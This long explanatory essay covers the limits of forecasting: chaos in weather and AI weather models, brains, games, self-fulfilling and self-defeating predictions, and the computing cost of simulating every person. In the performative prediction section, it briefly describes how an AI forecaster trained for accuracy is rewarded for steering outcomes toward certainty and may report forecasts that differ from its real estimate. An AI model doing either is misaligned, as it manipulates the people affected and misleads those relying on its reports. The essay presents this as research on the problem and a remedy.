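Selz and Craig simulated this with a conventional model, which solves the equations of physics on a grid with points 2.5 km apart. They started the runs with differences a thousand times smaller than today's uncertainty. Within 12 hours their squared measure of the differences had grown about 100,000-fold, so the differences in wind speed had grown about 300-fold, doubling every hour and a half. After about two days the growth had slowed to one doubling a day.

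As a result, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first halving of the starting error adds one day, the second adds half a day, the third a quarter of a day, and so on. The total gain never exceeds two days, however many halvings follow.

Forecasters have not reached this regime yet. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect takes over once the starting error falls to about 10% of its present size. Until then the simple formula works fairly well, and cutting the error tenfold should extend forecasts by a little over three days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study which found that such a cut would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. They also cite simulations in which weather that started from nearly identical conditions stayed more alike than unrelated weather for 17 days in the middle latitudes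 and over 20 days in the tropics.

### What AI weather models add

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten conventional models at forecasts of up to about ten days. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather and don't solve the equations of physics. Selz and Craig (2023) compared the computing time of one of them, Pangu-Weather, with that of conventional simulations. A set of three-day runs took 16 processor-hours with Pangu-Weather, 2,900 with a conventional model of similar resolution, and 1.3 million with the 2.5 km grid. After three days, the errors in high-altitude wind were about the same in all of them, even though the 2.5 km runs used about 80,000 times as much computing as Pangu-Weather. This was a single case, and Selz and Craig checked accuracy only to confirm that the models were working.

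The AI weather model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. When Selz and Craig made the differences between starting conditions a thousand times smaller, those differences still grew at the ordinary slow rate, as if better measurement could extend forecasts forever. In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when the same program ran on a different type of processor.

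Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that coarse-graining explains both why these models lack this physics and why they forecast so well. The training data leave out small and fast motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on the large scales but not their rapid error growth. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system. A network trained on the full data reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

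Pangu-Weather, which comes in separate versions for different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. The hourly version has to run 24 times as often, so part of the drop may come from its own accumulated errors, which makes the toy atmosphere better evidence.

*S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applies the same idea to longer forecasts, using a model that predicts only the slowly varying parts of the weather. The model performs about as well as the ECMWF ensemble between two weeks and two months ahead, and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six. Predicting less detail lowered λ in the formula. But coarse-graining leaves out some of the physics, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that this is one reason AI models do poorly on extremes without precedent in their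 training data, which are often the events that matter most.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit most directly. They tested whether any starting state would have let GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, produce a good long forecast. They ran the model, compared its forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each input had contributed to the error, adjusted the inputs slightly and repeated this. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

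Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim offer them as proof that good enough starting states exist, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. But the adjusted inputs may simply compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same inputs to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%.

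Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the doubt more serious. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the model, again with knowledge of the outcome. Over 36 starting times, this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day cut it by 87%. Since changing the model works about as well as changing the measurements, the improvement does not show that the measurements were at fault. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure of their 30-day result, because the method may have fitted the particular outcomes too closely. The two-week limit is still less secure than textbooks suggest, but nobody has yet shown how to beat it in a real forecast.

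### Brains

Meteorologists can measure error growth because they have good equations and can run them twice from almost the same starting conditions. Nobody has equations of that quality for a brain or a society, so the evidence about how errors grow in them is much less direct.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence on chaos in the brain, relying largely on a 2003 review. Single neurons can behave chaotically. The standard equations for a nerve cell, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on squid, can produce steady, regular or chaotic firing depending on the conditions. In a group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, researchers found that uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

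Nerve tissue can also move in and out of chaos. When experimenters flash a light slowly at a retina, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes rhythmic when the animal smells an odor it has learned.

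For the whole brain, the evidence comes mostly from EEG, in which electrodes on the head record the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some researchers found signs of chaos in normal EEG recordings, but others showed that certain kinds of random noise produce the same signs. If normal brain activity is chaotic, the chaos involves too many variables for anyone to reconstruct it from the recordings. The evidence is much clearer for epileptic seizures, which follow a simpler chaotic pattern where uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The rate at which uncertainty grows starts to fall some minutes before a seizure, which can help doctors predict it.

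AI Impacts concludes that completely predicting or controlling a human brain is impossible. This is probably true of the brain's detailed activity. If errors double every 0.4 seconds, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about four seconds. But someone's arrival at work tomorrow morning can be nearly certain even if their brain activity is unpredictable a few seconds ahead, because habits, clocks and employers keep correcting small deviations. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable long in advance. Chaos limits a social forecast only if it affects the behaviour being forecast, and the recordings do not show whether it does.

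### Traffic, markets and games

Studies report that traffic flow can vary chaotically, and AI Impacts considers this some of the clearest evidence of chaos in interactions between people. Xu and colleagues describe phantom traffic jams, which form without any accident or roadworks, and attribute them to stop-and-go waves. In a 2008 experiment, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to circle a 230-metre track at a steady speed. Small differences between drivers grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam then moved backwards around the track at about 20 km/h.

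This is instability but not necessarily chaos, because the small differences grew into a regular wave. It would have been hard to predict which driver would stop first, but anyone who knew the density of cars could have expected a jam, and the jam moved at a speed typical of those on real motorways. We should therefore be cautious about inferring chaos whenever a small cause has a large effect.

Financial markets provide weaker evidence of chaos. Some researchers reported it in prices, but AI Impacts is sceptical, partly because traders would exploit and so remove any pattern they found. In 1991 the economist David Hsieh showed that American stock returns were not independent over time. He attributed this to alternating calm and turbulent periods, and found no good evidence of chaos.

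The best theoretical case comes from games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer asked whether players who learn from experience would reach the Nash equilibrium that economists often assume. They simulated pairs of players with many possible moves and randomly chosen payoffs. Each player gradually came to favour moves that had earned high payoffs, and gave less weight to older experience.

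The outcome depended mainly on how long the players remembered and how far their interests conflicted. With short memories, play settled into a single stable pattern. With long memories and largely shared interests, it settled into one of a great many patterns. With long memories and conflicting interests, play was often chaotic and never settled. The chaos could involve so many variables that it was practically indistinguishable from chance. The players' winnings went through quiet periods and sudden bursts, much as market prices do. James Sanders, Farmer and Galla extended the model to more players in 2018 and found that play settles under a narrower range of conditions as the number of players grows.

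These results give a reason to expect chaos in competitive parts of social life, even if everyone learns by a simple, fixed rule. They do not show that chaos occurs there, because real games rarely have random payoffs, and many of the most important ones, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, reward people for doing the same thing.

### Noise and chaos in social data

There is hardly any direct evidence about how chaotic whole societies are. AI Impacts says it has little expertise here and mentions the question of whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history. Historians disagree about this, and they cannot rerun a century with one person missing. Researchers can run an agent-based model twice from nearly identical starts, but this measures chaos in the model, and no model of a society has earned as much trust as meteorologists place in their weather models.

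The alternative is to look for chaos in historical records, where it is hard to tell from noise. The difference matters because better measurement extends the forecast of a chaotic system (though only logarithmically) but doesn't help predict pure chance. In simple cases the two are easy to separate. Repeatedly applying 4x(1 − x) produces numbers that look random, and consecutive values have a correlation of zero. But if we plot each value against the next, the points form a curve, which rolls of a die would not, and a few dozen points are enough to reveal the rule.

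This works because the next value depends on only one number. If it depends on many, an analyst has to find past situations similar to the present one before checking whether they developed in similar ways. Finding a match to within a tenth of each variable's usual range takes about 1,000 records with three independent variables and about 10^20 with twenty. Official quarterly figures for economic output in the United States begin in 1947, so there are about 320 records. A chaotic economy with twenty important variables would therefore look just like a noisy one, even if every measurement were correct and the rules never changed. In fact, economic statistics contain many errors, and laws, technology and habits have changed a great deal since 1947.

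But such counts don't prove impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, yet AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster must wait for a close match to today's weather, but a neural network learns rules that carry over between situations and regions. An AI might likewise learn much more from social records than estimates based on matching suggest. But it would start at a disadvantage because the rules of social life, unlike the physics of the air, vary between places and decades.

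## Predictions that change the society they describe

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. A forecast can be self-defeating. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then jams because so many drivers take it. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

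The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that his conclusion was too strong, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance.

### Finding a forecast that stays true

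Suppose 60% of voters would choose a certain candidate if nobody published a forecast. Each percentage point of predicted support above 50% costs her a quarter of a point, because some supporters decide she is safe and stay at home. If the forecaster publishes a share x, her actual share is

f(x) = 0.6 − 0.25(x − 0.5)

Suppose a candidate's vote share is f(x) = 0.725 − 0.25x when the published forecast is x. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong. The forecaster needs a fixed point, an x for which f(x) = x. Solving 0.725 − 0.25x = x gives x = 0.58, so if the forecaster publishes 58%, the candidate gets 58%.

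Such a point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the line where the result equals the forecast and ends on or below it. Because the graph is unbroken, it must meet the line somewhere. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

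There may be several fixed points. Suppose when a supervisor predicts a share x of depositors will withdraw, a share 3x² − 2x³ withdraws. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% would all come true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds that if people want to do what others do, and fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not. But a forecaster who can choose which forecast comes true is influencing what depositors do as well as predicting it.

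### Where the method fails

If f jumps, there may be no true forecast to publish. Perdomo and colleagues give the extreme case of an event that happens if its predicted probability is below 50% and does not happen otherwise. Famine might follow this pattern if governments sent food only when the predicted probability reached 50%. Famine would then follow a forecast of 30%, while a forecast of 70% would prevent it. Thresholds like this are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level.

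People can deliberately create a jump by trying to falsify the forecast. If someone always does the opposite of what a published forecast says she will do, no machine can publish a correct forecast of her behaviour, however accurate its model of her is. In a large electorate, scattered contrarians matter less because they may only change the slope of f. But an organised bloc with the deciding votes could falsify any announcement of who will win.

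The most common problem is probably that nobody knows f. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how much people will believe the forecast, because each level of belief has its own fixed point. If half of the voters in the example believed it, the effect would be half as large, and publishing 58% would produce 59%. Even the direction of the effect may be uncertain. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that polls may move voters towards leading parties or towards trailing ones, and that published studies differ on how strong both effects are. A faster computer can solve f(x) = x more quickly, but it still needs data to find f.

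Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) further weakened the 1954 result. In its model of an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Helbing (2011) was more hopeful in *FuturICT*, a proposal for a very large social simulation project. He expected that enough data on the situation would show in advance whether a forecast would defeat itself, fulfil itself or have no effect. He also cited experiments showing that designers can make recommender systems that remain useful despite feedback. For example, a navigation app could divide drivers between two roads instead of recommending the same route to everyone.

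### Learning the reaction by retraining

A forecaster who doesn't know f can publish a forecast, observe the result and try again. Companies do something similar when they retrain a predictive model on data that the previous version influenced. The table shows what happens in the election example if the forecaster publishes each result as the next forecast. In the last column, the reaction is six times as strong, so f(x) = 0.6 − 1.5(x − 0.5), and the fixed point is 54%.

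| Round | Forecast, weak reaction | Forecast, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 84.4% |

With the weak reaction, each round divides the distance from the fixed point by four. With the strong one, each round multiplies it by 1.5, so the forecaster never reaches the fixed point even though it exists.

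Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the loss's smallest upward curvature around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the table. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if the condition does not hold.

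The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. This seems doubtful for a society over long periods, because people learn how a model works and find new ways to exploit it.

Later work has relaxed many of the other assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extended the result to more complicated losses, using a stricter condition on how the data respond. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists extensions to gradual reactions and to games. Perdomo then removed the need for continuity in cases where predictions affect only the outcome. His method tries a sequence of prediction rules, correcting for past errors, and then picks one of the rules at random for each forecast. Its forecasts are calibrated however people react, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative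 Prediction* (2026) proves, also without assuming continuity, that random mixtures of models from a broad class of learning methods are stable.

In the famine example, the forecaster could announce 50% half the time and 49.9% the other half. Famine would follow only the second announcement, so it would happen half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast. These forecasts are calibrated but useless, since anyone who knew the threshold could predict each case perfectly. The method also needs many trials, and halving its error takes four times as many. A forecaster may get thousands of trials with loans or school results, but not with revolutions.

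Perdomo's example shows that a calibrated forecast can also be far less accurate than one that pushes the outcome toward certainty. Whatever probability the forecaster announces, the true probability is one percentage point closer to 50%. Calibrated forecasts therefore stay near 50%, with an average squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% instead makes the true probability 1% or 99%, respectively, and cuts the error to 0.01. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy would therefore make the event either almost impossible or almost certain.

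A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that when an AI system's forecasts can affect the outcome, training it to forecast accurately also rewards it for making the outcome easier to predict. Its best-scoring forecast may therefore differ from its actual estimate of the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines a remedy in which training ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

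Predictions that influence people can also make the data about them misleading. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that changing the world through predictions trades off against learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An app's developers could then see excellent results among existing users but be badly wrong about everyone else.

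### Secret forecasts and forecasts that someone acts on

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, where nobody announces the forecast. An AI could avoid reactions to its announcements by keeping its forecasts secret, but anyone who acts on a secret forecast can still change the outcome. A campaign that secretly learns it will win a district, and moves its volunteers elsewhere, may lose it.

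Trading on a price prediction can also change the price. Suppose a trader discovers that a share priced at $100 will be worth $110 tomorrow. If she buys enough shares, she pushes the price up to $110 today, and it doesn't rise tomorrow. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published patterns that had predicted American stock returns. Compared with the period the original researchers had studied, the profits from trading on these patterns were 26% lower after that period ended and 58% lower after publication. Some of the patterns were probably flukes, which would explain part of the first drop, but the further drop suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. An AI with better predictions could make a great deal of money at first, but the more it traded, the faster its advantage would shrink.

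Using a model can also make it more accurate. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula prices options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that the formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Option prices departed from the formula again after the stock market crash of 1987.

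The economist Robert Lucas identified a related problem for governments in 1976. Statistical rules estimated under one policy may change under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation varies around 2% for years, and everybody expects 2%. The data then fit the simpler rule that unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that trusts this rule raises inflation to 6% and expects unemployment of 3%. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, leaving higher inflation and no lasting drop in unemployment.

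The two equations fit the old data equally well, so no amount of computation could distinguish them from those data alone. Lucas proposed modeling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology they use. An AI might do this better than economists have, or learn from places that tried different policies. For an entirely new policy, though, it would have to rely on its theory of how people form expectations.

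### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict future knowledge. If we could predict today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already know it. He applied this to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, because none can predict its own future results before reaching them.

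The best reply to Popper's argument is that a forecaster can often predict a discovery without knowing its content. Helbing counts Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, among the few long-term trends that people can forecast. Engineers relied on it for decades without knowing how later chips would work. Such coarse-grained forecasts fail when the content matters, as when a discovery makes a new weapon cheap. Popper's argument also concerns a predictor's own future knowledge. An AI that had already solved a problem could predict what human researchers would find, but it could not predict its own discoveries in the same way.

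### Two predictors that model each other

Suppose two powerful AIs, A and B, compete, and each tries to simulate the other completely. A's simulation of B must include B's simulation of A, which includes A's simulation of B, and so on without end. Neither machine could store all these nested simulations. Each would also have to finish before the other to use the result.

They could still use simplified models. If A wins when both choose the same side of a coin and B wins when they differ, each can choose at random and correctly predict that the other will choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute in larger games. If their interests coincide, as when two drivers decide which side of the road to use, they can announce their choices and keep to them.

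In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved a limit on prediction that holds even for machines with infinite memory and speed. The proof relies on the fact that a predictor is part of the universe it predicts, and does not depend on chaos or quantum uncertainty. Wolpert treats any predictor as an inference device, which has a set-up, such as the question somebody gives it, and a yes-or-no answer. A device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, some set-up guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value.

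No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer "Will your answer be no?" In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) applies the same idea to two devices, Bob and Alice. Bob must say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice must say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. They cannot both be right, so two devices whose set-ups can be chosen independently cannot infer each other. Wolpert also proved that no two devices can fully emulate each other.

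These theorems refute Laplace's claim in a narrow sense, since no intellect inside the universe could be certain of answering every question about its future. They limit practical forecasting much less, because they rule out only guaranteed success. Wolpert shows that when chance is involved, two devices can each be almost always right about the other if the conflicting pair of questions rarely comes up. If each device is independently given one of its two questions at random, the conflict arises half the time, and they cannot both be right more than 75% of the time.

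The theorems also do not imply that elections or wars are unpredictable, unless the outcome depends on the predictor's own answer in this contradictory way. They allow one-way prediction. Among any group of devices with independent set-ups, at most one can infer all the others, so a single AI could in principle predict everyone else as long as none of them could predict it.

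## Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate everyone

Wolpert's theorems leave open the possibility that one machine could predict everybody else. Whether it could do this by simulating people individually depends on how detailed each simulation has to be. Simulating every brain synapse by synapse would probably take far more computing power than the world has. Simulating only people's decisions might take less than a hundredth of the world's computing power, but the amount needed rises quickly if the forecaster wants many runs or wants the answer well in advance.

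### One brain, then 8.3 billion

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. His main method was to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. On average, a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

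Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. He bases the upper figure partly on the brain's energy use. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, and he warns that neuroscientists don't agree on any of these numbers.

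If simulating one brain takes 10^15 operations a second, simulating all 8.3 billion people would take 8.3 × 10^24 operations a second. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the simulation would need about one H100 for every person alive.

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it now stands at about 45 million, or 4.5 × 10^22 operations a second. The conversion to H100s is rough because Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed on low-precision arithmetic and ignores differences in memory. Simulating every brain would take 8.3 billion H100-equivalents,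 about 180 times the 45 million. The 15 million in January 2026 drew over 10 gigawatts, so at the same efficiency 8.3 billion would draw about 5,500 gigawatts, which is more than the world's electricity supply.

Memory is an even tighter constraint than speed. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strength of every synapse, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step. Storing that much for everyone would take 8.3 × 10^25 bytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 45 million of them hold 3.6 × 10^18 bytes. The storage needed is about 23 million times that.

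Carlsmith's figures are also for matching a brain's abilities, which may take much less detail than reproducing what a particular person will do. Nobody has settled how much detail the latter requires. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that there is no official list of the components a brain simulation must include, and argues for adding certain non-neuron cells and chemical signalling to the wiring diagram. At the high end, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimate that tracking individual molecules would take 10^43 operations a second for one brain. If each operation erased one bit, Landauer's principle implies that this would take at least about 3 × 10^22 watts per person, so the sun's entire output could power simulations of at most about 13,000 people.

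A forecaster would probably gain little from simulating brains in such detail. If small errors in a brain's activity double within a second, a perfect copy made this morning would soon differ from the original in its details, leaving mostly habits and circumstances predictable. A model using much less computing power might capture those.

### Simulating decisions instead of neurons

The cheaper approach is to have a language model decide what each person does. The cost is

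operations per second = people × decisions per day × tokens per decision × operations per token / 86,400

Suppose everyone makes 100 decisions a day that are worth simulating, and that simulating each one requires a model to read and write a total of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^10. Simulating one person would take 2 × 10^15 operations a day, and simulating everyone would take about 1.9 × 10^20 a second, which is the full output of about 190,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

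The table compares these computing requirements with the estimated 45 million H100-equivalents in the world today. The last column is for an ensemble of 1,000 runs.

| Level of detail | Operations per second for everyone | One run, as a multiple of the world's AI computing | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 1.9 × 10^20 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Brains, at 10^13 each | 8.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
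| Brains, at 10^15 each | 8.3 × 10^24 | 180 | 180,000 |
| Brains, at 10^17 each | 8.3 × 10^26 | 18,000 | 18 million |
| Molecules, at 10^43 per brain | 8.3 × 10^52 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^33 |

The figure for decisions depends on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A model that uses 50 times as many operations per token and reasons for 10,000 tokens before each decision would need 96 million chips for a single run, about twice the world total.

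These figures are also for simulations that run only as fast as the real world, which would give no advance warning. To simulate a year in one day, a forecaster needs 365 times as much computing power, or 70 million chips for one run of the decision model. That is more chips than the world has, and an ensemble of 1,000 such runs would take about 1,600 times the world total.

But a forecaster who wants only totals can simulate a sample, as pollsters do. With a million simulated people instead of 8.3 billion, simulating a year 1,000 times in one day would take about 8.4 million chips, less than a fifth of the estimated total. Sampling works less well when the outcome depends on who is connected to whom, or on a few large actors, like the depositors who drove the bank runs of March 2023.

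Limited computing power rules out simulating everyone's neurons for now, but not a fairly elaborate simulation of their decisions. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would reach 8.3 billion H100-equivalents in about five years, but there would still be far too little memory and probably too little electricity.

### What the largest simulations actually ran

Two projects from 2026 report numbers that make them sound like simulations of whole societies. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) generated 8.3 billion descriptions of people, about one for every person alive. Each can specify up to 1,290 attributes, such as age bracket, English proficiency and tolerance for risk. A program invents most of the people by drawing attributes one at a time, with odds that depend on those already drawn. For example, someone in North America whose main language is English will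 probably be assigned native English proficiency and cannot be assigned "no proficiency". Other descriptions draw on real sources, including Wikipedia biographies, product reviews and surveys.

The study included only 18,189 trials, or one for every 456,000 of its 8.3 billion descriptions of people. In each trial, a language model played the person in one description and filled in a questionnaire, talked to a chatbot, or used a website or app. The trials shared no information, so no simulated person could influence another.

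Li, Hao and colleagues ran 400 further trials to test whether the models behaved as their descriptions specified, such as being cautious or impatient. Another language model judged that they did in 366. Six people also rated how well 100 of the descriptions matched the real sources behind them, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. Neither check compared simulated choices with those of real people. The project is meant for testing digital products before release, and the researchers say that studies with humans are still necessary before anyone applies the results to real populations.

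Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, came closer to simulating a population. They built descriptions of 500 million households from survey data, with 36 attributes each, and simulated 12 million of them. A small neural network called YN-mini decided whether each household would put off a large purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it. It did this twice per household, once with a purchase goal and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000 yuan. An accounting program then calculated each household's cash, debt and repayments for the next twelve months, half the length of the loans. In just under four hours, 14 chips produced 24 million choices and 288 million monthly accounts.

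The neural network therefore made only two decisions per household, and the rest was calculated with arithmetic. The program also kept each household's accounts separately. The share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points under the higher limit, but no simulated bank lent less in response, and no shop raised its prices because more people were buying.

The run provides a rough check on the estimate above. Each chip handled about 119 choices a second. If everyone on Earth made 100 choices a day, a simulation would have to handle 9.6 million a second, which would take about 80,000 chips at this rate. But YN-mini has only 421 million parameters, about one twenty-fourth of the 10 billion assumed above. If each choice took about 1,000 tokens, the chips ran at only about a tenth of an H100's top speed. At that efficiency, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 2 million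 chips rather than 190,000.

Li, Wang and colleagues checked their models against reality in two ways, neither of which involved the 12 million households. In one, YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6% of the survey answers given by people who were not in its training data, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question.

The other check used the recorded spending of 1,060 real households in a year when China cut its income tax. Each household's forecast used its earlier spending for the first eight months and a model's simulation for the last four. The best model's average error was 2% lower than the error from assuming that every household would spend the same as before, but its average forecast was 20% below actual spending. YN-mini's error was 38% higher than the error from that assumption.

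Other results from the project suggest that the simulated households follow rules that real ones do not. All 2.4 million households whose decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase under both conditions, a result that Li, Wang and colleagues flag for testing against real demand. In a smaller experiment, raising the purchase goal and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the descriptions were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when the same descriptions were in Chinese. Simulating 12 million households, or 8 billion, would make the estimates more precise but would not correct such errors.

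### The dispute over planning an economy

Economists have argued since the 1920s about a related problem, whether a central planner could work out what an entire economy should produce. In the early 1990s Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that computers had become fast enough. They wanted to calculate the total labour that goes into each product, including the labour in its materials. If a coat takes two hours to sew and uses three metres of cloth, and each metre takes one hour to make, the coat contains five hours of labour. Making the cloth requires yarn, making the yarn requires machine time, and so on, so the planner has to solve a set of simultaneous equations, one for each product.

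For 10 million products, the textbook method takes about 10^21 calculations, which would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer over a million years. Cockshott and Cottrell pointed out that each product uses perhaps 100 others directly, and that a planner can start with a guess and improve it over about 20 rounds. This takes 10^7 × 100 × 20, or 2 × 10^10 calculations, which the same supercomputer could finish in 17 minutes.

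The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied to Cockshott in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that this only adds up the resources a plan requires once somebody has chosen the plan. Choosing it means comparing different products and different ways of making them, which is much harder. Shalizi had estimated the cost in an earlier essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With n quantities to choose, m constraints such as the supply of steel, and an allowed error of ε, the best guaranteed methods take a number of steps proportional to

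(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, the work grows as n^3.5. By one estimate, the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. A plan must also specify where each product is needed, because a coat in Smolensk is of no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 places, the problem has 12 billion quantities and takes 1,000^3.5, or about 3 × 10^10, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years.

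To redo this calculation for present hardware, suppose that one H100 solves the 12-million-quantity problem in a second and that any number of chips can share the work perfectly. The 190,000 chips from the decision model would then finish the thousand-year plan in about two days, and the estimated 45 million chips would finish it in about 12 minutes. But Shalizi adds that goods must also be distinguished by date if they spoil or people need them at particular times. If the plan specifies every good for each day of the year as well as each place, all 45 million chips would need about 21,000 years to finish it.

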